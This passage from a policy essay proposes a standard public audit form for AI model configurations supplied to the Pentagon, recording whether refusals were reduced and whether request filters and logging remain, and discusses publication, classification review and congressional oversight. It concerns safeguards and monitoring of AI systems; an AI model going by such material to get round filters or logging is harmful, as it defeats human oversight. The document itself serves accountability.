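The form contains no prompts, missions or intelligence sources. It separates changes that the term "fully unlocked" would lump together, so a reader can see that the supplier reduced some refusals but left the filters and logging in place. The auditor must be free to answer "could not check", because a yes-or-no form would encourage guesses.

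Some answers might still be useful to an enemy. If a named unit's model has no cyber filter, for example, an enemy could infer that the unit may be preparing to attack networks. The auditor could instead publish totals for groups of configurations, such as 37 of 40 having a working request filter, without naming the other three. This would protect the units but make it harder for the public to hold a particular office responsible. Publishing the individual forms after a year or two would restore some of that accountability.

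The Pentagon would insist on checking each report for classified information, and could use that check to suppress embarrassing findings. OpenAI had a similar right over the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in. A fixed form would limit this suppression, because an official could black out an answer but could not soften its wording or drop the question. A fixed publication date would make it obvious when a report was withheld. The armed services and intelligence committees should receive the complete classified version, so that people outside the Pentagon could compare it with the published form and object if a blacked-out answer hid a missing safeguard rather than a military secret.
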